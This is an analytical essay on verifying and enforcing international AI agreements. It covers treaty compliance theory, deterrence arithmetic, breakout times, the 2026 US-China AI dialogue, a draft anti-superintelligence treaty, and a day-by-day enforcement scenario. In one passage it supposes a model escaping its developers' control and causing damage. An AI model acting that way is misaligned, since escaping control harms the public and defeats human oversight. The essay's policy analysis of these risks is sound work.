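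Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in docks where spies could count them. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain's navy feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Better inspection methods can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then concluded it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead provided for narrower inspections and a factory sensor that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

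Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the secrecy problem arose in important cases, but not that it caused all that spending. A change in Soviet politics may also partly explain the missile treaty, which the model attributes to better procedures. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

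AI looks difficult to inspect under the theory in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how closely it is integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is closely integrated. One data centre may run a chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and an army's analysis of satellite photographs on identical chips.

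Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that tells one state only whether the other is complying. Baker and colleagues propose secured machines that would do this for AI inspections. Both governments would still have to trust whoever built and operated the machines.

### Help or punishment

One school of thought holds that punishment matters much less than the formula implies. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They don't claim to have proved this and doubt that anyone could, because a researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

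They make this assumption for practical reasons. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes change their minds about those interests while negotiating. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as routine because they don't have time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following. An official who proposes to break the treaty has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy.

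When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is more often an unclear text or a lack of capacity than a decision to cheat. The remedy is then to clarify the rule, settle the dispute, or provide money and expertise. Some breaches are also tolerable as long as overall compliance is good enough for the treaty's purpose. They describe sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and elsewhere call the effort to write them into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006).

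Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, that governments may be signing undemanding treaties that they can keep without enforcement. They illustrated this with a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district rehearse far less than those in the next one but make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

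They call the missing variable "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts those tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to make both countries comply. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so longer punishments are needed to deter cheating. Under the example's assumptions, even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

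Downs and colleagues argue that the penalty has to match what the violator could gain, not the harm it does to others. The treaty need not specify the penalty. Dai notes that Downs and colleagues also showed that some American-Soviet arms agreements had no enforcement provisions but relied on an expectation that any dramatic breach would be punished.

The orchestra argument is hard to answer, because a high compliance rate doesn't show whether a treaty is effective or merely easy to follow. But the argument doesn't establish that demanding treaties work because of punishment. The Montreal Protocol demanded a lot, and both trade limits and Western money for closing factories helped bring Russia back into compliance.

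Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, also argued that a high chance of discovery deters even without sanctions because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. If detection lets rivals stop a secret project or catch up with it, the violator keeps *G* only when nobody notices, and the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × *q* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *G*. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, *S* has to exceed only 0.56 times *G*, a tenth of the original figure. This works only if the project is discovered before it is finished and somebody can respond.

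An agreement that stopped companies and armies from building the most capable AI they could would be a deep one. Members that tried to comply and failed would need the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend, but routine could not be relied on to stop a government from cheating when it thought its security was at stake.

### What the statistics on treaties show

The broadest statistical study of treaties appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their team's findings. The team searched about 24,000 records, identified 224 quantitative studies, and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. These 82 studies covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

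The team was comparing outcomes as different as child labour and foreign investment, so it converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect as groups. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature linked to better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

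Outside trade, this apparent support for the enforcement school depends on two environmental treaties. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The result therefore can't show how well enforcement works in a security treaty, which is what an AI agreement would most resemble.

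Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Poirier told Nautilus that such treaties worked equally well with or without them. One possible reason is that each party to a trade treaty can punish a breach by withdrawing its own concessions, whether or not the treaty has an enforcement mechanism.

One weakness of the method is that a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not its size, so a tiny effect in a huge sample can score as high as a large effect in a small one. Selection also affects several of the findings. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries did better, but small groups may form because their members already agree.

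Effects were also largest when researchers measured them soon after signing. Poirier infers that the negotiations matter more than later legal enforcement. It is equally possible that governments sign up to changes they have already begun.

### Whether the NPT restrained anyone

Studies of the NPT face the same selection problem. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two explanations. Optimists say the treaty exposes cheating and gives domestic groups, such as nuclear power companies, a reason to press for compliance. Pessimists say it mostly attracted states that never wanted a bomb.

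Six of 13 statistical studies linked the NPT to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14 per cent. If those chances stayed constant, about half of the non-members and 11 per cent of the members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade.

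Matching can't fully account for secret intentions, and governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide that intention. But CSIS notes that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

The NPT probably did restrain some governments. No country has built a nuclear weapon while under NPT safeguards, and the inspectors' findings gave states that could punish violations a basis for acting. But many members could give up the bomb because an ally protected them or they had no serious enemy, so their *G* was modest. The treaty's success with them is weak evidence of how well a treaty would restrain governments that regard a technology as essential to their future.

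### What a government might gain by cheating on AI

The gain from an AI breach could be anything from a few months' commercial lead to lasting military dominance. A government might see a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 10 from a forbidden training run and a one-in-ten chance of dominance worth 1,000. Its expected gain, *G*, would be 109. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.6, the penalty would have to exceed 202 to deter it, compared with 19 if dominance were impossible.

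Fear of the technology, by contrast, lowers the penalty needed to deter. If the same government also saw a one-in-ten chance that the model would escape its control and do damage worth 1,000, its *G* would fall to 8 and a penalty of 15 would be enough. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore improve compliance more than any realistic sanction, though a government with great faith in its own engineers might ignore it.

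Some strategists would rather destroy what a violator stands to gain than add a penalty. Hatz describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which the threat of attacks on vital AI infrastructure would deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). States could make this threat without a Security Council vote, but they would have to detect forbidden projects early, and a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for one could start a war.

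### How short breakout might be

Breakout time in AI depends on the kind of breach.

| Breach | Plausible breakout time | What could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Weeks to months | Inspectors, if they can stop the run |
| Retraining an existing model for a banned purpose | Hours to weeks | Control over who has the weights |
| Copying weights to another country | Under an hour | Computer security |
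| Switching off a required safeguard | Seconds | Automatic controls |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in 27 minutes. Brundage thinks it may be feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top thousand. It may also be very difficult to learn whether a company has disabled a safety feature that was slowing its efforts to automate AI research.

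Some breaches happen too fast for any sanctions procedure to keep up. An agreement would therefore have to penalise earlier steps that take longer and are easier to see, such as refusing to install a monitor or moving model weights to an unapproved site.

For new training runs, the parties could lengthen breakout time as the Iran deal did, by limiting the equipment a state can use without inspection. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while 10,000 would need almost ten months. A ban on uninspected clusters of more than 10,000 chips would therefore leave some time for a response. That time would shrink if a violator linked several clusters, and it would halve every year if better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given ability.

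### Accidents by companies and decisions by states

A company might break an AI agreement without meaning to. Its engineers could miscount the operations in a training run, or a model could turn out to have a forbidden ability. A penalty can still make the company more careful, even though there was no decision to deter. If better records cost €2 million and reduce the chance of an accidental breach from 10 to 2 per cent, they are worth buying once the expected fine for a breach exceeds €25 million.

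Heavy fines for honest mistakes could also backfire. A company that expects the same punishment whether it confesses or gets caught has a reason to stay quiet, which lowers *p* for every other kind of breach. Regulators could reduce the fine for companies that promptly report a mistake and stop the run. Small firms and poorer countries may need technical help more than fines, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

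A government can exploit such leniency by presenting its own project as someone else's mistake. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 per cent, and said they had acted without the government's knowledge. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. The quantity was tiny and South Korea was cooperating, though critics suspected that its alliance with the United States had helped it avoid such a finding.

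Inspectors can seldom prove what a government knew about a breach, but they can observe how it responds once notified. An AI agreement could give the government a few days to halt the training run, preserve the records and admit inspectors. If it did all three, the case would go to technical staff and the national regulator. If it refused, the other parties could treat the breach as deliberate without proving who ordered it.

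## Putting the steps together for an AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither promise carries a penalty, and no government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to enforce a limit on AI. Researchers have designed much more extensive systems, which cover everything from finding hidden chips to sanctioning the state that hid them.

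### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI.

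The published commitments are a few sentences long. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

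*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda for November. The two sides would define what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and agree on what should happen to a side that failed to report. The last item would have been a small first piece of enforcement.

The American agenda was more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but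 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but this report is thin evidence of a new commitment.

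*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to verify because an inspector would have to see inside military command systems. Even a complete record could show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had time to think first.

It is unclear what the November round of the dialogue produced, or whether it took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as due that month. Neither government seems to have published results by early December. Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

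China also wants a wider forum. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the dialogue can't make binding decisions.

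The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, has gone further by drafting a legally binding treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must report to a conference of the parties on how they apply it. But the convention provides no fines or sanctions, does not cover national defence, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

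None of these arrangements lets anyone penalise a state. The Council of Europe's reports are a weak form of verification, and the US-China channel could help with detection if each side admitted its own accidents. Such channels can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline, which also had no enforcement provisions, in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within two months they agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests, though the hotline probably contributed less to the ban than the fear caused by the crisis.

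### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete agreement, with draft legal text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

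The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so the owner of a permitted cluster could secretly exceed the lower limit but would be unlikely to complete a banned run.

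Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times their proposed upper limit. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Better training methods would let developers build more capable models within any fixed limit, so the draft also restricts research into those methods. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because two researchers can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without the building and power line that a chip cluster needs.

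For detection, intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Known chips would move into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, built-in devices might show whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions.

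The draft gives the United States and China a special position at every stage. They are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, which can add other powerful states, and each may check compliance for itself. Governments that broke the rules or did not join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, the coalition would "disrupt" the forbidden project, which could mean anything from sabotage to an air strike.

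This design is the strongest available against third countries. The United States and China, which have the most influence over chips, finance and military force, would both want the project stopped, and a country could not escape the penalties by leaving the agreement. The design is much weaker between the United States and China. If council decisions need both votes, each can block a ruling against itself, as it can in the Security Council. Enforcement would then depend on mutual inspection and on each country knowing that if it resumes the race, the other will too.

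Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, ending the United States' lead, exposing some secrets and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think avoiding extinction justifies these drawbacks. A government that considers the danger much smaller than they do has little reason to agree.

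### How the designs compare

An "IAEA for AI" usually means an agency that sets safety standards, inspects advanced AI systems or the chips they use, and helps share the benefits of AI. Wasil notes it might also run an emergency centre like the IAEA's, which spreads information and arranges help after a nuclear accident. Such a centre would give the US-China incident channel the staff and procedures it seems to lack.

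An "NPT for AI" would copy the bargain behind the nuclear treaty. Most countries would renounce the most dangerous AI systems and accept inspections in return for access to safe ones. The leading powers would keep their dangerous systems but promise to limit them. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal that Wasil mentions, has some of the same elements. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and control chip exports.

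The nuclear version of this bargain has caused lasting resentment. The NPT commits its parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. India refused to join partly because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair. An AI version would face the same complaint, and countries that gave up advanced AI might also lose more commercially than countries that gave up bombs.

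Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a hybrid organisation, and their design mainly covers inspections. Its automatic trigger for visits could be added to any of the other designs.

| Design | Detecting | Ruling | Penalising | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | National intelligence, chip tracking, monitored data centres | Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans, then disruption | The coalition can treat the country like any other outsider; if the United States or China leaves, the coalition loses half its core |
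| IAEA for AI | International inspectors at declared sites, with some rights elsewhere | A board of governments | Referral to the Security Council | Inspections end unless the obligations stay with the chips |
| NPT for AI | The same inspectors, mostly in countries that renounced dangerous AI | The inspectorate's board | Loss of chips and AI services, then the Security Council | Supplies stop, but the country keeps the chips it has |
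| Uppsala hybrid | Continuous data on power, chips and cloud use, with automatic inspections | Needs a ruling body from another design | Needs penalties from another design | Outside monitoring can partly continue |

No design in the table fills all four columns for a great power. The proposal by Scher and colleagues gives up independent rulings to gain heavier penalties, and an IAEA for AI does the reverse. Any of these designs would be stronger with an expert panel whose findings stand unless every member votes to reject them. But the parties would have to accept the panel before they knew whom it would rule against.

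### Whether inspectors are worth having without penalties

Wasil thinks an AI inspectorate would be worth having even though the great powers would decide whether to enforce its findings. During the dispute over Iran in the 2000s, governments could draw on years of IAEA inspections, reports and technical briefings. Without a body that many countries trusted, each government would have had to rely on its own spies or an ally's, and they would have spent more time arguing over what Iran had built.

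Wasil adds that compliance with agreements varies from decade to decade, depending on who governs and how well countries get on. An AI agreement could still succeed because it has to hold only until researchers learn to control very advanced systems. Wasil imagines that they might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do so.

Iraq is a serious counterexample to Wasil's argument. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, but the United States, whose decision mattered most, invaded the same month. The inspectors' report did help other governments decide against supporting the war, so the information had some value, but less than the argument requires if the United States or China breaches an AI agreement.

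The argument about time also depends heavily on how often agreements collapse. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, an agreement would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years, 21 per cent of lasting 30 and 8 per cent of lasting 50. The limits in the Iran deal held for about four years. Even that much time could be valuable, provided someone used it for safety research and a single lapse did not produce the system everyone feared.

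Inspections might speed up a race, because a confirmed breach gives the other side a reason to abandon its limits. But without inspections, rivals would act on rumours. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force before satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few.

### Whether to build institutions before a crisis

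Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most work on treaty design is premature, because a good design can't create a missing political incentive. Leicht's example is the naval race after the First World War, which continued for four years despite its cost. The powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

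On this view, none of the main players wants an AI treaty enough to make the concessions it would require. The United States has most of the leading developers and can regulate them by itself, so it needs little from other countries. Washington would be suspicious of any country that joined a plan led by China. Middle powers have no leverage, and the leading countries may see their proposals as attempts to catch up. Verification would also require the United States and China to open their most valuable technology to inspection.

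Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and each keeps changing its mind. In Leicht's example, India and much of the EU hardly reacted to their place in the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, though they should have fought hard over it if they had grasped what was at stake. Officials began the EU's AI Act as technical market regulation, but political leaders reopened its compromises once AI had become a major issue. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could go through several such reversals.

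Leicht therefore expects narrow deals during a crisis, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or a rogue group acquiring a dangerous model. Leicht wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals that tired leaders could adopt late at night, and to brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. Leicht admits this is dangerous, since the peacemakers of 1919 worked under similar pressure and produced the Treaty of Versailles.

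The 2026 talks fit this account fairly well. They began inside trade negotiations, they are bilateral, and they committed neither side to giving up much. But the United States also showed more interest in dealing with China on AI than Leicht expected.

Leicht's best example, the Iran deal of 2015, points to the main weakness in the argument, which is that a crisis deal on AI would have no existing inspectors to send. The Iran deal was a narrow response to one danger, but it relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which was then 58 years old and already had trained staff, laboratories, seals and a legal basis for entering Iranian plants. Similarly, OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, less than six weeks after the attack on Ghouta, because the organisation already existed.

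Equipment also takes time to develop. Tamper-resistant chip meters are years away by the estimate Ansari cites, which is too long to leave the work until a summit. Leicht seems right that governments won't accept binding limits yet, but it doesn't seem to follow that only draft texts are worth preparing. Friendly governments could train a small team of inspectors and test the instruments in a few volunteer data centres without a treaty.

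### Whether Washington and Beijing should go first

Some proposals start with a deal between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Wagman's pact and Goldstein and Salib's threat of trade restrictions both assume such a deal, and Scher and colleagues build their coalition around one. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190. They can also inspect each other directly, as most pairs of states did in past arms control, without first creating an organisation and agreeing on who runs it.

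A joint pause by the United States and China could also gain substantial time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That would be long enough to bring in the few governments that control the chip supply, and they could then make joining the agreement a condition of access to chips.

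The first objection is that an agreement between two parties has no neutral judge. If American inspectors say that a Chinese data centre broke the rules and China denies it, no third party can decide who is right. The United States and the Soviet Union created a joint commission in 1972 to discuss complaints about treaty violations in private. It settled many technical complaints, but not the dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States discovered the radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted that it was a violation only in 1989, under a different leadership. Disputes over AI training runs would need to be settled much faster than that.

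Other countries may also refuse rules that two rivals wrote for them, and China's public support for the UN makes it harder for Beijing to defend such a deal. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in 1967. Other governments won changes, including the promise of disarmament talks, and most of them eventually joined. The IAEA was already ten years old in 1967, so the two powers did not have to choose between a bilateral deal and an international body.

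A bilateral deal could set up a neutral panel from the start to establish disputed facts, such as how many chips a site held. Each country might name two technical experts, and those four would choose a fifth from a third country, as is often done in commercial arbitration. The two governments would still decide the penalty, but they would at least not be arguing over the count.

### An undeclared cluster, day by day

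To see where a case would stall, suppose the parties have capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations and require owners to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Satellite images and power data then suggest an undeclared cluster in a member state. It has 33,000 H100s, which would reach the cap in 89 days at 40 per cent of full speed. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a small town.

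The example gives the inspectorate the strongest rules from the designs above. An anomaly is enough to trigger an inspection, and nobody has to make an accusation. Once the inspectors have ruled out simple explanations, the government has three days to halt the computing and let them in. Refusal is itself a breach. An expert panel rules on the facts. Chip suppliers then stop deliveries, and heavier sanctions need the Security Council's approval.

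All the times in the table are assumptions, counted from the day the run starts. The run lasts 90 days, just long enough to pass the cap.

| Stage | Small member that cooperates | Small member that refuses | Great power that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors flag the site | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| The government has answered questions | Day 24 | Day 24 | Day 44 |
| Inspectors get in, or the government refuses | Day 27, and the run stops | Day 27 | Day 65 |
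| The expert panel rules | Day 48 | Day 34 | Day 72 |
| Suppliers stop chip deliveries | Not needed | Day 41 | Day 79, if they dare |
| The Security Council votes | Not needed | Day 64 | Day 102, with a veto |
| Governments apply UN sanctions | Not needed | Day 94 | Never |
| Share of the run completed | 30 per cent | All of it | All of it |

The system works if the small state cooperates. For example, a company might have hidden the cluster from its own government, which would then have strong reason to shut it down. Inspectors would still have to look for saved copies of the model, because developers make them during training. By day 27 the owner would have a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it might already be on a server abroad.

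In the second case, the penalties do not stop the run. The panel can rule within a week because it only has to decide whether the government refused access. But the loss of future chips does not stop the 33,000 already running, and UN sanctions take effect four days after the run has finished. Even this schedule is optimistic, because the table allows 50 days from the first sign of a breach to a Council vote on sanctions, and in Iran's case that took 1,592 days, about 30 times as long.

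The United States and China could act faster together. They could threaten the government directly, freeze its bank accounts and press its neighbours to cut off electricity. If the chips needed a new licence code every 30 days, the run would stop between day 41 and day 71, with 46 to 79 per cent of it complete. But no such licensing system is in general use. And a small state backed by a great power, such as an American ally hosting an American company's data centre, would soon resemble the case in the third column.

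When the inspected state is a great power, the first delay is over access. The government says, perhaps truthfully, that the building is a military site, and spends three weeks negotiating over which rooms inspectors may see. The panel can still rule on day 72, while the training run is under way. This is an improvement on the IAEA, where governments would have to vote. The Security Council stage then ends in a veto.

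Enforcement then depends on the other great power, which could stop exporting chips or minerals, or suspend its own limits. Stopping exports would hurt, but too late to affect this run, and suspending limits would start another one. In terms of the deterrence test, the inspectors have made detection nearly certain, but the chance of a timely penalty remains close to zero. Publishing the panel's finding would still let rivals improve their defences and would embarrass the government in front of its allies.

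Halting a run on a mistaken suspicion would also cost an innocent owner money. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, stopping 33,000 of them for a week costs the owner $11 million. The parties would need a fund to compensate innocent owners, or governments would resist every order. Once inside, inspectors could often avoid this loss by letting the computing continue while they watched.

Under the lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose, this cluster would exceed the limit in about 21 hours, too soon for any procedure to respond. Enforcement would have to rely instead on their rule against unmonitored clusters. Inspectors could show a breach by counting 17 chips at an unmonitored site, without knowing what the chips had computed.

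Detecting the site earlier would help more than speeding up any vote. A 45-megawatt data centre needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment, which usually take many months to install. An AI agreement could require states to submit the design of a large data centre before any chips arrive, much as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. If monitors flagged the unfinished building 60 days before the run started, instead of 14 days after, every later date in the table would come 74 days earlier. UN sanctions against the small state that refused would take effect on day 20, with 22 per cent of the run complete. With a great power, the other parties would have more time to negotiate, but the veto would still come, on day 28.
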